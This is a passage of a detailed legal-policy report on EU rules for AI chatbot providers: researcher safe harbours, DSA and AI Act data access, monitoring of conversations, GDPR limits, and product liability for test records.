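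*Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) interviewed researchers in the EU who measure internet traffic and services. Some were unsure of the legal implications of their work, while others assumed they were complying or left responsibility to their data suppliers. Legal uncertainty may therefore stop some researchers and lead others to take risks they haven't examined. For AI, Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Legal risk clearly deters some good research, but none of these studies measures how much AI testing the EU loses.

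### Since the 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer two safe harbours. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended users a transparent appeal. None of the seven leading developers they examined offered comprehensive protection at the time.

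Companies have since adopted more of the legal half than the technical half. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, eight excluded them.

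HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, but each company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research applies to new programmes by default. A safe harbour binds only the company that adopts it, so a prosecutor or someone whose data the researcher collected could still take legal action. OpenAI (2026) launched a reward programme for safety problems in March, but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

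The example provider should extend the Code's promise to anyone who follows its disclosure procedure, whether invited or not. The promise would protect only those who met its conditions, and few criminals report their findings to the company, which limits the risk of criminals posing as researchers.

### Why the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can get data for studying systemic risks in the EU from a very large platform or search engine, even if the company would not share it voluntarily. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. If they qualify, the coordinator can require the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the request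 only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant risks for security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

A separate rule gives researchers access to public data on these services. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access, including by prohibiting scraping in its terms of service.

The Commission can use its power of access under the AI Act to have independent experts evaluate a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Researchers have no right of access of their own and can only offer the office evidence.

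The Act's history explains part of the difference. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later to a law based on product safety, in which authorities inspect the goods. One practical argument for the difference is that anyone with an account can question a chatbot, but outsiders can't see what a platform recommends to each user. Another is that a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, so lawmakers have good reason to limit who can access it.

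The argument about accounts is weaker than it looks because, as Longpre and colleagues observe, a chatbot's answers are not publicly visible, unlike many social media posts. An outsider can test which answers the model is able to give but cannot see the answers 50 million people receive. A right to usage statistics and incident records would provide much of this information without releasing any weights. If the Commission designated the example provider's chatbot as a very large search engine, vetted researchers could request such data under the existing DSA.

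### A lab that finds home addresses

Suppose a university lab with an ordinary account asks the chatbot for the home addresses of 2,000 people who are not public figures, with web search switched off. On 5 April 2027 it checks the answers against public records and finds 40 correct. The lab chose the test itself, so it is a controller and needs its own legal basis, such as the university's public task or legitimate interest. Before the test, it should have carried out an impact assessment and considered using volunteers instead. At the same 2% rate, 200 volunteers would have produced about four correct addresses, enough to show a problem but not to measure it well.

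To support its result, the lab needs the questions, the dates, the model version and a note of which answers were correct. It can replace the names with codes and delete most of the addresses after checking them and contacting the people concerned. The company must be able to reproduce the leak, so the lab can keep perhaps five complete transcripts, encrypted, until the company confirms a repair. A 2% rate in a sample of 2,000 gives a plausible range of about 1.5% to 2.7%, and the lab can publish this result without any addresses.

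| Recipient | What the lab can send | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The method, the rate and the five transcripts, through a secure channel | At once |
| The 40 people | A letter explaining what the chatbot revealed and what the lab did with it | By 5 May |
| The data protection authority | The method and the rate; transcripts if it asks | At once, or if the company does not act |
| The AI Office | The method and the rate | At any time |
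| Colleagues abroad | Records without names or addresses | At any time |
| Journalists and the public | The rate and a general description of the method | From mid-May |

The lab sends the letters because Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to inform the people concerned within a month. It could hardly claim that sending 40 letters takes disproportionate effort when it has the addresses. For the other 1,960 people, whose names it used without learning where they live, a notice on its website should be enough. The lab's message to the company may also start the deadlines for the company's own reports to authorities.

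If the Code's limit applied, the company could delay publication by 30 business days, until about 17 May, depending on public holidays. The lab is not one of the company's chosen evaluators, so neither the limit nor the promise of no retaliation clearly applies to it. The lab should follow the Code's conditions anyway, so that if the company threatens to sue, it can show that it behaved as the company's own evaluators must. Security researchers often wait longer. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before they published their 2023 attack on ChatGPT.

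The company may ask for more time because publication would put people at risk, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. That is a good reason to withhold the exact questions until the repair works, but a weak reason to withhold the rate, because the rate doesn't help anyone find an address. If the company does not reply, the lab can ask the data protection authority to step in, and it can publish the rate in May while still withholding the questions.

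## Monitoring how people use the model

The university lab can find out that the chatbot gives away home addresses, but only the example provider can see how many people ask for them. Under the Code of Practice, the provider should look for this kind of misuse, which means examining some of its 300 million monthly conversations, many of them about illness, money or marriage. The DSA forbids lawmakers to impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send, but whether that ban helps a chatbot provider depends on how the law classifies chatbots.

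### Hosting service, search engine or neither

The DSA covers intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people provide. An answer the model writes hardly fits that description, so the company probably cannot claim the DSA's liability exemption for it. Other parts of the same product fit the law better.

| Part of the chatbot | Likely status under the DSA | Main consequence |
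|---|---|---|
| Answers written by the model | Probably none | No liability shield |
| Saved chats and uploaded files | Hosting service | Shield for users' material; duty to report threats to life |
| Public gallery of shared chats | Online platform, unless it is a minor feature | Complaint handling and protection of minors |
| Web search | Search engine | Extra duties above 45 million monthly users |

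On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The DSA defines a search engine as a service for searching "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT can do now that it has web access, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat function does not necessarily search the web, but the designation does not appear to separate chat from search.

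That decision does not cover other chatbots. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function, who are only part of ChatGPT's audience. The example provider has 50 million users in total, so it would reach the threshold only if 90% of them used web search in an average month. The provider counts its search users itself. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that all three services designated in August had reported their own numbers. Since the count is a six-month average, the example provider is unlikely to have a full figure before September 2027. If the Commission designated it on 1 October 2027, the extra duties would start on 1 February 2028.

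Counting as an online search engine under the Digital Markets Act can also be an advantage for a chatbot, because a July 2026 decision on Google makes such chatbots eligible for the company's search data, Search Engine Journal reports.

### What Articles 34 and 35 add for very large services

A designated service must assess systemic risks every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks listed in Article 34 are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to minors, public health or people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires the service to take measures against the risks it finds, such as changing its design, improving moderation or checking users' ages. These duties also cover a chatbot built into a very large platform, as in the Commission's proceedings over X's chatbot Grok.

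It is unclear whether a search engine's risk assessment has to cover ordinary chats. Article 34 extends to "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. A sensible middle position is to assess the model, since it also writes the search answers, without treating every private chat as part of the search engine. Either way, the assessment should cover how the chatbot chooses and cites sources, because Article 34 lists media pluralism.

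Some of the listed risks show up only in conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had chats with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Producing such a figure means classifying people's mental state, which creates health data. However, a provider needs to classify far fewer conversations to measure a risk than to catch each case. If such signs appeared in 0.15% of the example provider's conversations, a random sample of about 144,000, or one in 2,000, would estimate the rate to within 0.02 percentage points. The provider could delete the labels once it had the total.

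### What the Code asks providers to watch

The AI Act requires a post-market monitoring system only for high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, signatories to the Code's safety chapter commit to gathering information after release on whether the model's risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and privacy-preserving logging. Signatories can choose among these methods, none of which requires scanning every chat.

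The choice is narrower in practice because a provider may need monitoring to justify releasing its model. The Code also gives monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Suppose the example provider has told the AI Office that its model's knowledge of pathogens is acceptable because a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and suspicious, catches dangerous requests. The provider then has to run that classifier on all traffic.

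To minimise data as the GDPR requires, the company can run the classifier while the model is answering, keep no result for conversations that pass, and store only the flagged passage of the others, with a code in place of the user's name. It should not reuse the flags for advertising or product research. When the model is offered through business customers, the company usually handles their users' data on the customers' instructions. But if it searches that data for misuse for its own safety purposes, it becomes a controller for that search and needs its own legal basis.

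### What the DSA permits and forbids

Under Article 7 of the DSA, a service does not lose its exemption from liability merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. But once a host finds illegal content, it knows about that content and must act promptly to keep the exemption.

Article 8 of the DSA bars legislators and authorities from imposing general monitoring duties, but a company may still monitor on its own initiative if data protection law allows it. The AI Act does not affect the DSA chapter that contains Article 8 and the liability shield, so the AI Office probably could not use the AI Act to make the example provider search all saved chats for illegal material. It could more easily require a filter for the model's answers, which are the company's own output.

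Article 18 requires a host to alert the police to a suspected threat to life or safety only once it becomes aware of relevant information. The host does not have to search for such information, but one that monitors use more closely will find more that it must report.

A provider can thus monitor for the Code without breaching the DSA. The GDPR is the greater obstacle.

### The data protection board's final guidelines

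The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026. They confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for voluntary searches for illegal content. The 2025 draft had urged companies to avoid using personal data in such searches as far as possible. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, the final version acknowledges that detection often requires personal data. Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 consultation responses.

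A company relying on legitimate interest still has to pass the necessity and balancing tests. In the draft, the EDPB asked companies to pay particular attention to whether users would expect the processing and whether it concerns children. It also thought most such detection would probably need an impact assessment, because it tends to involve systematic monitoring. In both versions, the EDPB states that an assessment is "likely to be mandatory" for very large services that identify systemic risks. The example provider should carry one out before release, whether or not its service is designated as very large.

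The guidelines concern illegal content, but much of what signatories to the Code are expected to detect is legal to write. For example, it is legal to ask how a virus spreads, even with bad intentions. The reasoning on legitimate interest should apply to legal content too, but the company will have to make that argument itself.

Sensitive data are a harder problem because a classifier that reads every conversation will process many about health, and legitimate interest does not lift the ban on processing such data in Article 9 of the GDPR. One respondent warned the EDPB that applying Article 9 to incidental data could hinder the removal of illegal content. The final guidelines recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest, which can justify an exception to the ban, but that passage deals with notices about illegal content. For a weapons classifier, the company would probably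 have to rely on the reasoning about search engines in *GC and Others*, which is the weakest part of its case.

### Limits on age checks

Article 28 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to protect minors, can support necessary and proportionate age checks, but the EDPB wants platforms to avoid checks that identify the user, such as a scan of an identity card. It also says platforms should not permanently store a user's age or age range "on the basis of Article 28 DSA alone". The draft's summary lacked this qualification. Respondents objected that a service needs the user's age to adjust its settings as children grow, and the EDPB now accepts that another law may justify storing it.

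A chatbot without a public gallery is probably not an online platform, so its provider has no Article 28 duty to rely on. If the example provider estimates users' ages from what they write, that is further monitoring, and the most likely legal basis is again legitimate interest. The proposed EU KIDS Act may provide a firmer basis. It would introduce age restrictions and safety-by-design requirements for AI chatbots and other services, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

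### Russmedia and the limits of the hosting shield

In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It claimed that a woman was offering sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The woman won €7,000 but lost on appeal because the court saw Russmedia as a mere host. She then appealed.

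On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia, an online marketplace operator, was a controller for the personal data in its users' advertisements. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying advertisements that contain sensitive data. Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption in the E-Commerce Directive, the forerunner of the DSA's liability exemption.

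A marketplace has to look at all advertisements to find the sensitive ones. The Court nevertheless held that these duties are not general monitoring, as EU Law Analysis (2025) reports. Verfassungsblog's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (2025) argues that they are, and that the ruling turns the liability rules for platforms upside down. That criticism is hard to answer as a description of what a marketplace now has to do. LexBlog considers the ruling a limited precedent, partly because Russmedia's terms gave the company "considerable freedom to exploit the information published". The heading of a new section in the EDPB's final guidelines mentions only online marketplaces and their advertisements, which also suggests a narrow reading.

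The example provider publishes nothing when a user chats privately, so it has nothing to check before publication. But if it ran a public gallery and Anna Berg's neighbour shared a chat there that mentions Berg's multiple sclerosis, the company would make that chat available to everyone, much as Russmedia did with the advertisement. Many chatbot terms also let the company reuse what people write, which makes the situation even more like Russmedia's. The company should screen chats for health data about named people before they enter a gallery, or not offer one. If Anna Berg sues under the GDPR, being a host will not protect the company, because the DSA leaves the GDPR unaffected.

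### Private messages and child abuse material

The ePrivacy Directive (2002/58) prohibits anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or intercepting their communications without consent. Since December 2020 it has also covered internet messaging, webmail and similar services through which people write to one another. The ban probably doesn't apply to chatbot conversations, because only one person takes part in them. Even if the company counts as the other party, it is reading messages addressed to itself, which is hard to describe as interception.

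Different rules may apply to group chats, in which people talk to one another as well as to the model. If the ePrivacy rules cover the processing, the company cannot rely on the GDPR's legal bases instead, as Wünschelbaum explains from the Court's 2025 ruling in *Inteligo Media*. The company could not then rely on legitimate interest, and would need the consent of everyone in the group or a law that permits the scanning.

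One such law exists, a temporary exemption only for child sexual abuse, which lets messaging services search voluntarily for abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. In March 2026 Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed after 3 April. Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission proposed. The member states finished adopting a revived version on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipients can read.

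CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) repeats the Commission's figures that, over three years, reports of newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold and reports of grooming rose twelvefold. Reports also rise when companies search harder, so these figures do not measure how much abuse there is. But voluntary reports help the police find victims, so the gap of almost four months probably did harm.

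A chatbot that talks to one person at a time probably never needed the exemption. Under the GDPR, the example provider can compare uploaded pictures with hotlines' lists of known abuse images, without anyone having to open the pictures that do not match. If it adds group chats, it can use the exemption there to look for abuse material, but not for requests about weapons or hacking. To find those requests, it could run its classifiers only on messages addressed to the model, or ask all participants for consent when they join.

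### A 0.1% error rate and 300 million conversations

The EDPB warned in its draft that even a fairly low error rate may produce many errors on a very large service. Suppose the example provider's weapons classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. With 300 million conversations a month, that is about 300,000 false flags, or 10,000 a day. Suppose also that one conversation in 100,000, or 3,000 a month, is a real attempt to get dangerous help, and that the classifier catches 90% of these.

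It then flags 302,700 conversations, of which 2,700 are genuine. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each, for 120 hours a month, would get through 1,440, so the company would need about 210 reviewers, more people than the AI Office employs.

| What the company does with the flags | Conversations people read each month | Share that are genuine | Reviewers | Genuine cases found, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
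| Reviews all of them | 302,700 | 0.9% | 210 | 2,700 |
| Runs a slower, more accurate classifier first | 8,430 | 29% | 6 | 2,430 |
| Reviews a random 1% | 3,027 | 0.9% | 2 | 27 |

The slower classifier in this example correctly dismisses 98% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the genuine cases. The company misses 270 more cases a month, but its reviewers avoid reading almost 300,000 harmless conversations. Real results would probably be worse, since two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the slower one dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, the company would need about 43 reviewers. Six reviewers would be too few anyway for a service in 24 official languages, unless they worked from machine translations.

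The classifier's errors cluster on certain users. If they fell at random, about 7% of users with six conversations a month, or 3.5 million people, would be falsely flagged at least once a year. Instead, the classifier may flag a toxicologist or a crime novelist every week and most other users never, so strangers would read much of some people's work. The company can show reviewers only the flagged passage, hide the account name and record who opened what. If it hires a contractor abroad, the GDPR's transfer rules apply as they do to foreign evaluators.

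Human review also matters when the provider acts against a user, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In another 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, about its credit scores, the Court held that even a score can be such a decision if a bank draws strongly on it. A reviewer who approves whatever the classifier flags would not satisfy Article 22. The example provider can let the classifier block a single answer, which rarely has serious consequences, but a person with time to read the context should decide whether to close an account. For chats it hosts, the provider must also give the user its reasons.

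A few flags will concern a threat to someone's life. In its ruling on Meta and the Bundeskartellamt, the Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on legitimate interest to share data with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because doing so is unrelated to its business. A legal obligation can justify the sharing, and Article 18 of the DSA imposes one if the company hosts the conversation. If a court decided that a chatbot is not a host, the company would have to rely on the GDPR's provision for protecting someone's vital interests, or on a recital that treats reporting a possible crime in individual cases as a legitimate interest. Either could support occasional reports but not regular reporting to the police.

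Article 18 requires a report on suspicion alone, and a mistaken report can send police to a novelist's home. The company should therefore have a second, senior reviewer check every case before reporting it. If 50 of the 2,430 genuine cases each month involved a threat to life and each check took 20 minutes, this would add about 17 hours of work a month.

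## Recording test results that can become evidence in court

If the chatbot later hurts someone, a court can order the example provider to give the person suing it the reviewers' notes on flagged conversations and the red team's transcripts and reports. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise testers to write down as little as possible. That is poor advice for a company that fixes the problems it finds, but the 2024 Product Liability Directive gives a company that would rather not know about problems a reason to follow it.

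### Models as products and components

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, even if the software runs only in the cloud. The example provider offers its own chatbot, so it is liable for the finished product however the model inside is classified.

The classification matters when another company builds on the model. The directive doesn't mention general-purpose models, but it defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A health app that sends every question to the example provider's model depends on such a service. If the model is defective and makes the app defective, an injured user can sue either company for the full amount, and the one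 that pays can try to recover some of it from the other.

The model provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. This is easier to prove if the provider warned app makers in writing that the model makes mistakes about doses, so it has a reason to share test results with customers. A customer that substantially modifies the model outside the provider's control, and then sells the result, counts as a manufacturer itself.

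A provider would probably fail if it argued that a chatbot's wrong answer is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product, though no court has yet tested this argument under the new rules. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the newspaper had only printed what an author wrote. A chatbot produces its answer by running software, and the recitals include software because it can cause damage "through its execution". They also give live traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a service that can make a product defective.

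### Harm and defects

Any individual can claim compensation, including someone who never used the chatbot. The company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage has been abolished. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination are not enough for a claim by themselves. For example, JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive would make the seller of such an agent pay for injuries but not for lost money. Anna Berg would have to rely on the GDPR for the disclosure of her diagnosis, unless the disclosure caused her a medically recognised psychological illness.

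A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so the usual notice that the AI can make mistakes will not protect the company. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable, such as the misuse to be expected from children. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

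Under these rules, a safer later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the company can fix a flaw found in testing without conceding a lawsuit. But a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Everyone who uses a given version of the chatbot gets the same weights, so if the company loses one case, many later claimants could benefit.

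### Disclosure and the presumptions of defect

If the man whom the chatbot told in May 2028 to double his dose sues the company, he must first present enough facts and evidence under Article 9 to make his claim plausible, such as hospital records and a screenshot. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) suggests this could include design documents, source code, training data and test reports. The court can also make the company compile existing material into a new, understandable document.

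Courts should refuse broad searches for material unrelated to the case. The man could probably obtain earlier complaints about doses and the results of tests on medical advice, but not the red team's transcripts about pathogens. The Code of Practice focuses most on tests concerning weapons and cyberattacks, and records of those tests will seldom matter in an ordinary injury case.

He still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

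- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm he suffered;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Once he has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect is likely or that it likely caused the injury. He does not have to explain how the model works. If the same version recommended a double dose in 20 of his expert's 300 attempts, a defect would look likely. Freshfields calls this a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, although the recitals say the legislators wanted to avoid one. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

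The presumption about withheld evidence in Article 10 refers only to the duty to disclose evidence, which is separate from the rule on how to present it. Freshfields nevertheless thinks a company can also trigger the presumption by presenting evidence in a form that is hard to understand. A company that never ran a test has no report to withhold, but it also has no results of its own to offer if it later has to rebut a likely defect.

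### Whether breaching the AI Act triggers a presumption

Lawyers disagree about which AI Act duties are "mandatory product safety requirements". According to Reed Smith, gaps in the compliance files of high-risk systems could trigger the presumption, and models with systemic risk face similar requirements. Freshfields distinguishes rules about the product, such as cybersecurity, from rules about the provider's procedures, such as documentation and risk management, and doubts that the second group counts. But the same article later gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

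The distinction fits the wording of Article 10 better than the example does. The claimant must show that "the product" does not comply with a requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. Most duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act govern the provider's conduct rather than the model's properties. Those in Article 55 also concern large-scale harm, and one patient's overdose would not count as a systemic risk.

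| AI Act duty | What it governs | Would a breach trigger the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Mostly the product | Probably, if an intruder's changes to the model led to the injury |
| Reduce systemic risks | Partly the product | Perhaps, if the injury was part of a large-scale harm |
| Evaluate and red-team the model | The provider's work | Probably not |
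| Document the model and report serious incidents | The provider's work | Probably not |
| Keep safeguards against abuse images | The product | Probably, if a person shown in an image suffers psychological illness |

Recital 46 of the directive provides the strongest argument for a broader reading, because it extends the presumption to products that lack legally required logging functions. Logs do not themselves make a product safe, so the legislators may have wanted to include rules that only help people prove their case. But a logging function is at least a feature of the product, and the AI Act requires it only for high-risk systems.

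Breaking a promise under the Code should not trigger the presumption either, because the Code is voluntary. A court could still consider the breach, among other circumstances, when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect.

Complying with the AI Act helps the company less than some expected. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued, while the directive was still a proposal, that claims about systems that meet official standards would become "much more difficult, if not impossible". That seems too pessimistic about claimants' chances, because the directive excludes liability where compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect, and no rule requires a chatbot to recommend a double dose.

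### What the scientific-knowledge defence demands

Under Article 11, a company is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not by what the company knew. In the overdose example, the defence would fail even if the provider had never tested medical answers, because any competent tester could have asked about doses.

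The defence is more promising for a new weakness, such as one exposed by a kind of prompt that nobody had described before. The company would have to show which test methods existed and that they would not have found the weakness. The directive does not require the company to have run those tests, but a record showing that it ran them and did not find the weakness would be the most convincing evidence. Without records, it would have to rely on an expert to reconstruct the evidence years later.

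Knowledge gained after release probably counts too. The company can update its chatbot at any time, so the product remains under its control, and recital 52 covers knowledge throughout that period. Article 11 mentions both the release and the period of control, so defendants will argue for the earlier date. If courts follow the recital and researchers publish a new attack in January 2028, a company that has not tested for it by May will be in a weak position.

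Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

### The cost of finding a rare harmful answer

If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would give 3,000 such answers in a month with 300 million conversations. Testers would need about 300,000 realistic conversations, a thousandth of a month's traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 10,000 conversations, the chance would be under 10%.

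Suppose also that one dangerous answer in 1,000 injures someone, which makes three injuries a month, and that everyone injured sues. Each successful claim costs the company €50,000. Testing costs €50,000, and a repair that prevents 95% of the dangerous answers costs €150,000. Claimants win 60% of their cases, or 90% if a test report shows that the company knew of the flaw and left it alone. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the company's four choices over the first year:

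| Choice | Injuries | Claims won | Compensation | Testing and repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then repair before release | About 2 | 60% | €54,000 | €200,000 | €254,000 |
| Test, but do not repair | 36 | 90% | €1,620,000 | €50,000 | €1,670,000 |
| Do not test, but repair after three months of complaints | About 10 | 60% | €310,000 | €150,000 | €460,000 |
| Neither test nor repair | 36 | 60% | €1,080,000 | €0 | €1,080,000 |

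Testing and repairing costs the least and results in the fewest injured people. But a company that tests and does nothing pays €590,000 more than one that never tested. Liability can therefore discourage testing if a company fears it will find a fault it cannot afford to repair. In this example, doing nothing becomes cheaper than testing and repairing once the repair costs more than about €976,000.

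However, complaints soon inform the company of the problem and create the record it avoided by not testing. If claimants won 90% of cases from the fourth month on, the company that neither tested nor repaired would pay about €1,485,000, and not having tested would save it only €185,000.

The company should also record how it checked the repair. Testers would need about 6 million conversations without the dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that it now appears less than once in 2 million. Testing only questions about doses takes far fewer conversations, because the dangerous answers are concentrated there.

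The AI Act requires the example provider to test whether its model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, but does not clearly require it to test for dosing errors. Liability therefore has the most influence on tests for everyday harms, since those harms are the most likely to lead to lawsuits.

### Evidence from other industries

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell argued that no-fault liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate dangers. A company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger gains by finding out, because it can then prevent the harm. The theory assumes that a test report does not change who wins in court, so the example above gives a different result.

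Studies of American companies suggest that the effect of liability depends on its amount. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) found that liability costs raised manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by about 15% at the sample average, but reduced it where those costs were very high. Research spending is a loose measure of safety work because it also pays for new features.

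Liability can also affect companies further along the supply chain. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines medical implants after lawsuits greatly increased the liability risk for suppliers of the plastics used in them. Patenting of new implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not fall significantly. A model provider resembles those suppliers. If it worried enough about liability for medical apps, it might forbid customers to build them, which would harm app makers and patients.

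The closest evidence on record-keeping comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, because a court might later see the document. This supports the worry that providers will avoid fully recording red-teaming results, although American rules usually require much broader disclosure than European ones.

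A hospital system in Michigan began to investigate medical errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. The results still suggest that admitting mistakes need not cause a surge in lawsuits.

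None of these studies covers AI testing under European law, but together they make it plausible that legal risk reduces companies' written records more than their safety work. The example provider can reduce the temptation to write less down by requiring a decision on every serious finding, with a named person, a date and a reason. A report that ends with "we accept this risk because the repair would block correct advice for thousands of patients" is still awkward in court, but much better than a report that nobody answered.

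### Trade secrets, legal privilege and confidentiality

Trade secrets do not exempt a document from disclosure. A judge can limit how many people see it or attend the hearing, or order the company to produce a redacted version. The German industry federation BDI, which fears abusive lawsuits, wants stronger protection and a restrictive reading of the new rules, according to its entry in Germany's lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (2026). The chambers of commerce also criticised the disclosure rules, and DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) calls for preserving fair procedure.

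These complaints are reasonable for source code and training methods, which a competitor could copy, but less so for failure rates. The directive has a more serious gap for transcripts that contain usable instructions for a weapon. Its specific confidentiality measures apply to trade secrets, and such instructions may not qualify as trade secrets. A judge would then have to protect them under the general rule that disclosure must be proportionate and take account of third parties' interests.

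Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a lawyer and a client, and it depends largely on national law. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not extend it to in-house lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that it does not cover communication with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations. Copying a lawyer into an email does not turn a test report into legal advice. The example provider should keep legal opinions and test results in separate documents, so that it can disclose the results without disputes over the opinions.

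Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and other authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. This covers the Model Report that the example provider sends to the AI Office, but it binds the authorities, so it does not stop a court from ordering the provider to disclose its own copy. EU competition law goes further. Directive 2014/104 forbids courts to order disclosure of cartel members' confessions made in return for leniency, though it does not protect documents that existed before the confession. Legislators could give the same limited protection to a provider's voluntary explanations to the AI Office, while leaving the test results available to injured people.

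### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) proposed the country's first full reform of product liability law since 1989, and the Bundestag passed the law on 8 October. In Austria, Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament as of 4 December.

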